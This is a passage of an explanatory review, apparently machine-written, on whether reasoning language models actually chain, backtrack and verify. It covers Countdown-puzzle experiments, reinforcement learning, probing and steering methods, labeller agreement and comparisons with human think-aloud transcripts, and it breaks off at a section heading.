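# Do language models chain, backtrack and verify? Testing human terms for reasoning against what models do

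## What the operations are and how one looks for them in a model

Large language models are programs that continue text. Since 2024, developers have trained many of them to write out a long passage of working before they answer. These are called reasoning models, and the working is called the trace. A trace often reads like a person thinking aloud, who does a sum, notices that it doesn't work, tries again from an earlier point and checks the result. Researchers describe traces with terms from the psychology of human problem solving and from the artificial intelligence of the 1950s to the 1980s. Many papers use four of these terms, which are forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking and verification.

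In the older fields, these terms named procedures. An engineer who said that a program backtracked could point to the lines of code that made it do so. A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. When it writes "that doesn't work, let me go back", it may be carrying out a procedure of the older kind, or the sentence may simply be likely at that point in the text. The difference matters to readers who trust an answer because it includes a written check, since they assume that the model actually tested the answer.

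### Where the terms come from

In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Two years later Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a program could serve as a theory of how a person solves problems. The program explains the person's behaviour by generating it from simple steps, and the theory can be tested because the program predicts which problems the person will solve and how long each will take. Saying that a person and a machine perform the same operation was therefore, from the start, a claim about process. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented a successor, the General Problem Solver, which used means-ends analysis. In this method, the program compares the present state with the goal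 and looks for an action that reduces the difference. If that action is not yet possible, the program sets a subgoal of making it possible. The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* lists both means-ends analysis and working backward among the general methods in Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*.

Forward chaining means deriving new conclusions from known facts until the goal is among them. It became routine with expert systems, programs that companies began to use around 1980 and that stored knowledge as if-then rules. Such a program looked for a rule whose "if" part matched the known facts, added the "then" part to those facts, and repeated the process. XCON, which configured VAX computers, worked this way.

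Backward chaining starts from the goal. The program finds a rule that would establish the goal and treats the conditions of that rule as new goals, repeating this until it reaches facts it already has. Automated theorem provers use this method. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which draws 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, notes that backward chaining is efficient when there are many possible outcomes and the goal is clearly defined.

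Backtracking comes from search algorithms. Depth-first search treats the choices in a problem as a branching tree. It follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried option. The program records the open choices, usually in a stack, and when it returns to one, it restores the problem to its state before that choice.

Verification has a less definite origin. In a search program, it means testing whether the current state is the goal. In psychology, it is studied as part of how people monitor their own thinking. Li and colleagues define it as checking whether steps and conclusions meet criteria fixed in advance. They distinguish it from evaluation, which means judging whether the whole line of work is making progress. They also place all four operations on the middle of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system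 computes, the representations and procedures it uses to do so, and the underlying hardware. On this view, two systems could give the same answers to every question even if only one of them chains backward.

### One puzzle, four operations

Countdown is a number puzzle popular with researchers because its rules are short but solving it requires search. The solver combines the given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to reach a target. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) labelled four cognitive behaviours in the traces of small models. Their example puzzle is to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The solver first picks one of six pairs and one of four operations, then one of three pairs and one of four operations, then one of four operations for the last pair. This makes 24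 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 routes if the order of each subtraction and division is fixed.

Backward chaining narrows the search. The target 32 is 8 × 4, and 4 is on the list, so the remaining task is to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Forward chaining from those numbers can do this, since 30 − 25 is 5 and 5 + 3 is 8. Multiplying by 4 gives 32.

Suppose the solver begins with 30 + 4 = 34, which is close to the target. It cannot make 32 from 34 and the remaining numbers, 25 and 3, so it has to backtrack to the start, where all four numbers are available again. Now suppose it begins with 30 + 3 = 33 instead, sees that 25 and 4 cannot make the 1 it would need to subtract, and turns back. This is also backtracking, but it is a mistake, because (33 − 25) × 4 = 32. A strict depth-first search would have tried every continuation from 33 before turning back. A hasty solver and an exhaustive one might still write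 the same sentence when they turn back from 34, so the sentence can reveal little about the procedure that produced it.

Finally, the solver verifies the answer by recomputing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, comparing the result with 32, and confirming that each number appears exactly once.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, devised a format for writing out such a search in full. In this format, backtracking is a move between states that the search has already explored, and a goal check compares the current state with the target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example with target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the target too early because the 3 is still unused, and using the 3 gives 13 or 7. It returns to the root and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1. It then returns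 again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and ends with 5 + 5 = 10. At every return, the text names the state and lists the numbers available there, which traces in ordinary English seldom do.

### How a reasoning model writes and learns

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network reads everything so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, treat the work of a reasoning model as a chain of such steps, whose probabilities multiply:

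$$P(\text{trace and answer} \mid Q) = P(t_1 \mid Q) \times P(t_2 \mid Q, t_1) \times \cdots \times P(t_N \mid Q, t_1, \dots, t_{N-1}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid Q, t_1, \dots, t_N)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, and $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the tokens of the trace in order. Each token depends on the question and all earlier tokens, and the answer depends on the question and the whole trace.

Nothing in the formula removes a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that each token joins the text "irrevocably" and conditions everything after it, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) points out that a model treats its own earlier output as input, errors included. Written backtracking therefore differs from the classical kind. When a depth-first program leaves 34, it discards that branch and restores the four numbers. When a model writes "34 doesn't work, go back", both the 34 and the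 sentence dismissing it stay in the text, and the later computation has to work out from this longer text which numbers are free. Going back, for a model, consists of adding words and the effect those words have on the next ones.

There are experimental exceptions. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proposed giving language models a backspace action, and *Reviser* (2026) describes a model that can delete what it has written. Between 93 and 97 per cent of the outputs from the self-correcting versions of Reviser contain a deletion. But the tokens they delete most are common ones such as "the" and the comma, which looks more like copy-editing than abandoning a line of thought.

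The habit of writing long traces comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the successful ones more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the method's rise by the fact that a computer can check many reasoning tasks automatically. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, began with a model that had only learned to predict text and called the trained result R1-Zero. For each question they sampled 16 outputs. A rule-based program gave each output a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The training signal for output $i$ was its reward relative to its group:

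$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct output gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct outputs and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. Over the run, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, the traces grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

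Guo and colleagues placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. This makes the result impressive, since nobody told the model to check its work, but it also means that the reward didn't depend on whether a written check tested anything. When a trace ends correctly, training reinforces a useless "let me verify this" as much as the step that found the answer. Training separates the two only over many samples, if at all.

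R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so Guo and colleagues trained the released R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking before reinforcement learning. They then trained smaller models, called distilled models, to imitate R1's output. Many experiments on reasoning use the distilled models because their internals take less compute to examine. Some of the human tone in these models' traces is therefore the result of a deliberate choice.

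### Text, behaviour and mechanism

A statement such as "this model backtracks" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that a model backtracks can be about its text, meaning that the trace contains passages that look like backtracking. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues supported claims of this kind by having GPT-4o-mini search traces for patterns such as "This approach won't work because..." for backtracking and "Let's verify this result by..." for verification.

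A stronger, behavioural claim is that the model's answers vary as they would if it performed the operation. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues ran relevant tests using Countdown puzzles. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 written searches, produced by twelve hand-built search strategies, and trained a second model only on the clean solutions to the same puzzles. On puzzles with new inputs, the first model solved 51 per cent and the second 26 per cent, even though only about 57 per cent of the searches in the first model's training data reached a solution. The gap suggests that the first model made use of the dead ends it wrote, but longer texts also give a model more computation per puzzle, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. The researchers also checked whether the first model succeeded and failed on the same puzzles as any one of the twelve strategies, as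 it should if it had adopted that strategy. Its results were closest to those of strategies with one particular rule of thumb, but it did not predominantly follow any single strategy.

The mechanistic claim is that something inside the network performs the operation. For backward chaining on the puzzle above, one would want to find an internal state that represents "8 is needed" before the model has written an 8, and to show that the later steps depend on it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial example for backtracking. Shifting the internal state of distilled R1 models along a single direction produced more or less backtracking text, depending on the sign of the shift. This shows that an internal state helps cause the text, but not whether that state keeps track of an earlier choice and the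 options left there.

Textual evidence cannot establish the mechanistic claim, because a model can produce the same words by other mechanisms. Models train on text in which people often write "wait, that's wrong", and a good predictor of text will learn where such phrases tend to appear. It could do so from surface cues, such as the length of a calculation, without comparing any result with anything. Reinforcement learning may then make the phrase depend on a real comparison, or may preserve the phrase without one.

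The absence of verification phrases also doesn't show that a model isn't verifying. Late in training, one of the models in Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' study stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just wrote one attempt after another until one was right. A count of verification phrases would show a decline, but the model still stopped at the right answer, so it was presumably comparing its attempts with the target without writing the comparison out.

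### The tools and their limits

Labelling is the easiest method to use, and most of the others depend on it. A researcher defines the operations and has a language model label each passage of a trace. How good the labels are depends on the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for traces about moral dilemmas, human and model labels agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether verification was present and 79 per cent on whether it was strong or weak. Corrected for chance, the figures are 0.65 and 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a corrected figure of 0.71 for whether a trace backtracked at all. Jeong and colleagues used eight finer categories and found that GPT-5 matched the human majority in 64 of 84 passages.

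*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports a higher score for its step labels, 0.91 out of 1, but this measures agreement with a human who corrected the model's own output. The paper acknowledges that people labelling from scratch would probably agree less. Even perfect agreement would show only that two readers interpreted the text in the same way. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat their labels as descriptions of what the text expresses and do not claim that they are the truth about hidden states.

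To look beyond the text a model writes, researchers record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some piece of information from them. Jeong and colleagues took passages labelled with operations such as recall, deduction and arithmetic, trained probes on some of them and tested the probes on the rest. Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a passage with a given label above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For the model Qwen3-8B, the probes reached 0.94. A classifier that saw only the words reached 0.85, and one that knew only the passage's position in the trace reached 0.72. The activations do hold something beyond the words, but the words alone account for most of the improvement over guessing.

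A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Nor does a high score mean that the model performed the step properly. In traces with wrong final answers, probes recognised the type of operation almost as well in passages that contained errors (0.96) as in passages that did not (0.97). When Jeong and colleagues blocked the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, the signal for that passage's operation weakened. The signal therefore depends on context, but this result does not show whether or how the model uses the signal afterwards.

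Steering vectors go from reading to writing. The usual recipe, which Venhoff and colleagues followed, is the difference of means. One collects a set $D_+$ of examples that show a behaviour and a set $D_-$ of examples that do not, or simply the whole dataset, and subtracts the average activations:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-} \mathbf{a}(q)$$

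Here $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation for example $p$ at a chosen layer, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction in which the two sets differ on average. While the model runs, researchers add $\mathbf{u}$ to its activations or subtract it, and see how the output changes. Venhoff and colleagues built their vectors from sentences that GPT-4o had labelled, together with the token just before each sentence, where the model switches to the new behaviour. They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks.

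A change in the output is causal evidence, which no probe can give. But the averages reflect every difference between the two sets. Backtracking sentences differ from others in wording and expressed doubt as well as in function, and a vector that raises the frequency of "wait" would also raise the number of sentences that a labeller calls backtracking. One therefore also has to check whether the model returns to an earlier choice and whether its answers get better or worse. Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that it works better where the two sets of activations separate cleanly along $\mathbf{u}$ than where they overlap.

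Ablation tests a part of the network by removing its output, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing whether the behaviour survives. If the model stops checking its work when a component is removed, that suggests the component matters to checking. But removal can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, so some of the damage may be incidental. Other components may also compensate for the removal, making a component that normally matters look unimportant.

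Patching is gentler and more informative. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and measures

$$\Delta L = L(x \mid \text{do}(\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})) - L(x)$$

where $L$ is some measure of the output, $x$ is the first input, and "do" marks the forced replacement. Because the replacement comes from a known input, one can predict what the output should become and not merely that it should get worse. Take the puzzle again. If some activation stands for "8 is needed", then a replacement from a puzzle in which the model needs 6 should make it hunt for 6. A success would be strong evidence for that one link on that kind of puzzle. It would say nothing about how the network arrived at the 8, which takes further patches, and nothing about other puzzles.

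All of these methods require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders relax this requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction tends to produce features that respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers name them by reading the passages that activate them most. They can therefore find an intermediate quantity that nobody thought to probe for. However, the rebuilt activations are never exact, and what the autoencoder leaves out may matter. The names are also, again, labels given by a person or a model. A feature that responds to "wait" and "hmm" might mark doubt, a change of plan, or just those two words. To find out, researchers have to switch the feature off or turn it up and see what the model does.

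## Four behaviours labelled in a number game

Gandhi and colleagues began their 2025 study of cognitive behaviours with two models that responded very differently to the same training. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B are base models of similar size, not yet tuned to follow instructions or reason at length. Both went through reinforcement learning on Countdown. Each model wrote four attempts at every puzzle, and a program gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen ended at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30 per cent.

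The proposed explanation was that Qwen already had habits that Llama lacked. To count them, Gandhi and colleagues gave each trace to GPT-4o-mini and asked how many distinct times each of four behaviours occurred: verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting (naming an intermediate result to aim for before working on it). They used a separate question for each behaviour and included sample phrases, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. A model's score was its average count per trace.

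Before training, Qwen scored higher than Llama on all four behaviours. It also scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's accuracy jumped at the same time as it began to verify and backtrack more.

Two models provide only weak evidence of a correlation, since Qwen and Llama differ in their training data and much else. But there was reason to expect a causal link, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. A model that never backtracks is never rewarded for backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried teaching Llama the behaviours before reinforcement learning.

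### Giving a model the habits first

Gandhi and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles in each of five styles: backtracking alone, backtracking with verification, backtracking with subgoal setting, backtracking with backward chaining, and all four behaviours together. The instructions forbade any behaviour outside the chosen style. They then trained the models on 1,000 of the traces in one style, which they call priming, before applying the same reinforcement learning as in the earlier experiment.

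Two control datasets brought the total to seven. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the all-four traces. The all-four dataset also had a variant that kept only traces with wrong answers.

A further experiment took its examples from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, instead of from Countdown. Qwen-2.5-32B sorted the documents into a set that showed the behaviours and a set that hardly did, then rewrote each document as a question, a passage of thought and an answer. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other before the Countdown training.

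| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | (baseline) |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Level with Qwen or better | (main result) |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% | Any extra training on the answer format helps |
| Placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% | Longer responses help, whatever they contain |
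| The behaviours with wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions | Llama learned correct solutions from Claude |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen | The effect depends on Countdown examples |
| Mathematical text poor in the behaviours | Limited improvement | More mathematics, or the new format, is enough |

The results rule out all the rival explanations. The result with wrong answers is the most surprising, although a failed search can still contain a lot of correct arithmetic and many accurate remarks that a total misses the target. Learning a way of writing about a puzzle from these traces was enough to produce the effect in Llama.

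The controls leave gaps. All five styles include backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification would work without it. None of the Countdown datasets contains long, ordinary forward working, which would be a fairer comparison than placeholders because it contains real arithmetic. The mathematical text partly fills this gap, since both sets contain worked mathematics. But Qwen-2.5-32B was told to make sure the behaviours appeared when it rewrote the rich set, so the two sets differ in how they were rewritten as well as in their sources.

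### What training kept and what the labels missed

During reinforcement learning, the model primed with all four behaviours came to use backtracking and verification more often, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less often. But each of the two declining behaviours persisted when the priming had paired it with backtracking alone, which suggests that they are not simply useless for Countdown.

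A falling count could mean that the model stopped working back from the target, or that it kept doing so without writing it down. The second is plausible because late in training Qwen no longer wrote out its checks but still stopped at the right answer.

Stopping in this way is at least an outward sign of a comparison, and later researchers looked for the comparison itself inside a Countdown model. Backward chaining leaves no such sign when the model doesn't write it out. If a model with a target of 32 starts by making an 8 to go with its 4, it may have divided 32 by 4, or it may have tried a promising sum and been lucky.

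The experiments establish that training on text with these patterns helps a model learn more from later reinforcement learning, but not how it helps. Llama may have learned a procedure in which each written check determines what it tries next. Or it may have learned a format that fits many attempts into one response, so that more responses end in a reward, whether or not the remarks between attempts affect what it tries. Either explanation would predict the results in the table. A test that could distinguish them would be to alter a written check and see whether the next attempt changes.

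Gandhi and colleagues also suggested that a model needs the behaviours at the outset to make good use of longer reasoning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, cast doubt on this. They trained ten base models on mathematics problems with no priming and rewarded only correct answers. They then used GPT-4o to measure the share of responses to a set of olympiad problems that contained each behaviour. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0 to about 50 per cent, and the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.6 to 49.6 per cent. The reasoning behind the claim may still be sound, because reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that starts at a rate near zero, but a model evidently does not need to show the behaviours often at the start.

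The opposite happened with Qwen-2.5-7B. It showed the behaviours from the beginning and their frequency hardly changed, but its average score rose from 40.3 to 55.2 per cent, so these labels did not capture what had improved.

### Backtracking against many fresh attempts

If written backtracking is a real search procedure, it should help enough to justify the tokens it uses. Stream of Search compared training on full searches with training on clean solutions, but it could not show whether this was true because the searching model also used more computation per puzzle. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation.

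They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, a backtracking model learned from complete depth-first searches, including dead ends. A direct model learned only from the correct path in each successful search. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote many independent solutions and got credit if any of them was right. This scoring assumes that an outside program can recognise a right answer, which is easy for both games but not for most real questions.

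The direct model consistently beat the backtracking model on Countdown and consistently lost to it on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, so a solver that starts again loses little work. Their Sudoku grids had about 60 empty cells, so a solver that starts again discards much correct work.

Two other things held the backtracking model back on Countdown. First, it had picked up the inefficiencies of the depth-first program it learned from. It tended to reach more wrong endings before a solution on puzzles where the program had reached more, whereas the direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Second, the program had solved only 57 per cent of the training puzzles. Making the backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help. Training on a mixture of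 32 search strategies raised its score, but not to the level of the direct model.

The other handicap was having to write everything out. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each written search in the training data, the model did about as well as the direct model. It could evidently carry out that step without writing it, much as Qwen came to check its attempts without writing the checks out.

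These results test the label more directly than a count of phrases does. The backtracking model reproduced both the words of a depth-first search and its pattern of mistakes, which is behavioural evidence that it followed something like the procedure. However, this evidence comes from tiny models that learned a formal notation, and it may not apply to a large model that writes "let me go back" in English.

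Reinforcement learning then changed both Countdown models, although it used only puzzles they had already seen. The backtracking model solved nearly 70 per cent of puzzles, well above the program it had learned to imitate, and the puzzles it solved within a given number of mistakes were no longer similar to those the program solved. The direct model solved 42.5 per cent at the first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that further ones solved few additional puzzles. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning can improve a model more when the model writes out its search. A model that starts by imitating a known search method may also end up doing something that the method's name no longer describes.

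### How later studies changed the labels

Other researchers took up the four labels and often altered them. Zeng and colleagues replaced backward chaining with enumeration, which means working through a series of cases. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did the same in *AALC* because they considered backward chaining "less pertinent" to mathematical reasoning. That is debatable, since people who write proofs often begin by asking what would be enough to establish the conclusion. Dropping the label also means a study cannot test whether models reason this way.

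*AALC* also shows how hard it is to interpret a falling count. Its method rewards short answers once a model is accurate enough. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.9 per cent with an average of 288 tokens when trained this way, and 73.0 per cent with 395 when trained for accuracy alone. All four labelled behaviours became less frequent as the answers became shorter. *AALC* concludes that much of the checking and subgoal setting had been redundant, but the figures would be the same if the model had moved some of its checks out of the text.

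*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) extended the set to eight labels. It kept the original four and added problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and a category for non-productive steps, such as repeating a result. GPT-5.4 first divided each trace into steps, with every character in exactly one step, and then gave each step one label. This method measures each label's share of the whole trace, which the earlier counts could not. The table gives the shares for a 15-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning.

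| Type of step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | About 0% | 1.0% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% |

Even after training, the four original behaviours make up only about 17 per cent of the steps. Roughly two thirds of the trace is forward reasoning, setup and final answers, which the original labels don't cover. Subgoal setting and backward chaining rose here but fell in the Countdown model primed with all four behaviours. The models and tasks differ too much for these results to contradict each other, and Pardinas and colleagues draw no conclusion from such a small share of backward chaining.

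*ReasoningFlow* treats some of the operations as relations between steps, with eight labels for steps and fourteen for the links between them. A check is a link from a result to the plan for testing it, and backtracking is a link from one plan to an alternative. This is closer to the classical idea, because the labeller has to identify what the model is checking or abandoning. It also finds checks that a search for large-scale revisions would miss. The traces contained an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer.

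Different schemes still use the same word for different things. The *ReasoningFlow* annotation guide gives an example of backtracking in which a plan to consider whether temperature or gravity affects the pressure in a pool is followed by a plan to consider whether the pool is open to the air. Nothing has failed, and the second plan may just be the next item on a list. Pardinas and colleagues would not count this as backtracking, because their definition requires the model to acknowledge a failure and then change direction. Comparing how often two models backtrack therefore means little unless both counts come from the same scheme.

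Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, object to fixing the categories in advance, because researchers may then find only what they expected. In their method, a language model compares two reasoning models' traces on the same question and describes the features that distinguish them. It then looks for these features in other traces, and a simple classifier uses them to guess which model wrote each trace. When a guess is wrong, the language model proposes more features.

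Across twelve reasoning models, this revealed habits that the four labels do not cover. Small models often repeated the same reasoning without making progress, and a model specialised in programming wrote Python functions to solve about a fifth of a set of mathematics problems. The derived features distinguished models of different sizes with an accuracy 11.7 per cent higher than Gandhi and colleagues' fixed set. Five runs with different random seeds produced 93 features, which fell into 17 groups. Most groups appeared in at least four runs.

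However, these categories are not fully independent of the old ones, because the instructions to the language model give verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting as examples of what to look for. The method also selects features that distinguish two models, so it can overlook an operation that both perform equally often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also miss some differences.

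### How far labellers agree

Gandhi and colleagues made their counts repeatable by setting GPT-4o-mini to give its most probable response each time. This doesn't show that the counts are accurate, and their description of the procedure gives no figure for agreement with human readers. Counting keywords associated with reflection would be simpler, but Zeng and colleagues argue that such counts correlate only weakly with the behaviours themselves.

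The wording of the prompt may also affect the labels. *AALC* prints the prompt it gave GPT-4o, which tells the model to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". With these instructions, GPT-4o may well report a check where a neutral reader would see a stock phrase. The fall in frequency during training is more reliable evidence than the absolute level, because *AALC* used the same prompt throughout.

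*ReasoningFlow* tests agreement between labellers more thoroughly than the other studies do. Four of its authors labelled 31 traces, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.885 for step types and 0.919 for links. Both figures are high, but people who devised a scheme together probably agree more readily than newcomers would.

The automatic labellers did worse on links, which this scheme uses to record checks and backtracking, than on types of step. Against the human labels, the best language model scored 0.646 out of 1 for links and 0.865 for types of step. The score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels it finds. The paper's statistics on 1,260 traces rely on this kind of automatic labelling, so its counts of particular links are less reliable than its counts of steps.

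The paper also compares the labelled links with a measurement of how much the model's earlier steps influence its later ones. The researchers hide an earlier step from the model and record how much the probabilities of a later step's words change. On competition problems solved by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, these measurements predicted the labelled links little better than a rule that connects each step to the ones just before it. Either the model draws on different steps from those a reader would connect, or the measurement is too noisy to detect influence across long stretches of text.

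## People and models thinking aloud on the same problems

Counts of labelled steps in model traces are hard to interpret without a human comparison. If a model checks its work in half of its traces, whether that is careful depends on how often people check theirs on the same problems. Li and colleagues collected human reports to make this comparison, and their list of 28 elements of reasoning includes all four operations. The first version of their study, in 2025, had 54 human transcripts. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which has 1,346.

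### Thirty problems for people and models

Li and colleagues labelled about 192,000 traces from 18 models that worked with text, images or audio. To compare the models with people, they wrote 30 new problems that require no expert knowledge. Ten are story problems, which are calculations set in a narrative. Ten require finding the cause of some trouble and a remedy. The last ten are case analyses, which involve several parties with different interests and have no fixed method.

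Li and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and asked them to talk while they solved problems. Each person solved between 1 and 13 problems, and software transcribed the recordings. They discarded 19 transcripts that were nearly empty or not in English, which left 1,346 transcripts from 236 people. Fifteen models each wrote one trace per problem, for a total of 450 traces.

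One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is active on social media. A participant said the delay hurt "because timely texting is important to me" and planned an honest talk. The model Olmo-3-7B wrote more than twice as much. It first broke down "the situation the user described" and then listed possible diagnoses.

GPT-4.1 read every transcript and trace and scored each of the 28 elements as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Li and colleagues had refined its instructions on pilot transcripts that two people scored by hand. Longer texts contain more elements, and the median model trace had 475 words against 326 for people, so they adjusted each score for length:

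$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, $w$ is the number of words in the trace, and 368 is the median length of all traces. The correction is small at typical lengths. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a model trace of median length and 2.04 in a human transcript of median length. A score of 0 stays 0, even if the transcript was so short that the speaker had little chance to show the operation.

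### Reading the scores

| Operation | People | Models | People, if right as often as the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | About 1.47 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | About 0.51 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.46 | About 0.39 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | About 0.21 |

These are averages of presence scores, not counts, so a trace that checks one step and a trace that checks twenty can both score 2. If we ignore the length correction, an average backtracking score of 0.30 could mean that 15 per cent of the traces clearly backtracked and the rest did not, or that 30 per cent partly backtracked and the rest did not.

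Models score higher than people on all four operations, but the order is the same in both groups. Forward chaining is by far the most common, and backtracking is the rarest.

Part of the gap comes from how often each group succeeded. GPT-4.1 also checked each answer against a reference answer, accepting 507 of the human answers and rejecting 836. People were right about 38 per cent of the time, and the models about 80 per cent. In both groups, correct traces contain more forward chaining and verification than incorrect ones, so the more successful group gets higher averages even if people and models reason alike when they succeed.

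The last column roughly corrects for this by weighting the average human scores for correct and incorrect transcripts by the models' proportions of each. The correction removes more than half of the gap in forward chaining and about two fifths of the gap in verification. The gaps in the two rarer operations change little, but they were small to begin with. On these numbers, models put somewhat more of each operation into words than people do, a modest difference given how different the two kinds of reasoner are.

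### When each group checks its work

People and models differ more in when they use the operations. Verification is 71 per cent lower in model traces that end in a wrong answer than in those that end in a correct one, and evaluation of the attempt as a whole is 44 per cent lower. People also check less when they fail, but their verification score is only about 40 per cent lower.

The missing checks may not have caused the models' errors. Models check much less on some types of problem than on others. If they also fail more often on the types they check less, failed traces will contain fewer checks even if checking has no effect on the answer. Weaker models may likewise both check less and fail more.

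The type of problem affects models more than people. From story problems to case analyses, the verification score falls by 0.76 for models and 0.16 for people, and the evaluation score falls by 0.72 for models and 0.08 for people. Attention to goals and remarks about the reasoner's own abilities and knowledge both fall in models but rise slightly in people. Li and colleagues conclude that models monitor their reasoning where they can recompute an answer, which would fit training that rewards answers a program can check.

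Models may check case analyses about as much as people do, despite the size of the fall. If verification on the diagnosis problems lies about halfway between the other two types, the averages imply roughly 1.05 for models on story problems and 0.29 on case analyses, compared with 0.49 and 0.33 for people. The contrast between the two groups would then come mostly from the models' heavy checking of calculations. A model can recompute an arithmetic result, but it is less clear what a written check of a policy recommendation would consist of.

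Incoherence is also a much weaker sign of error in models than in people. Logical coherence, meaning consistency from step to step, scores 77 per cent higher in correct human transcripts than in incorrect ones, and the difference in models is less than a quarter as large. In the case analyses, GPT-4.1 found clear logical coherence in 99 per cent of model traces and 54 per cent of human ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models produce locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning has gone wrong. In a model trace, the lack of any checking is a better clue to an error than incoherence is.

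Some of the human incoherence may come from people who had lost interest or given up. Participants who failed also talked more about themselves, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems". These remarks reflect the speaker's confidence, but they interrupt the argument that GPT-4.1 was scoring for coherence.

### Starting before describing the problem

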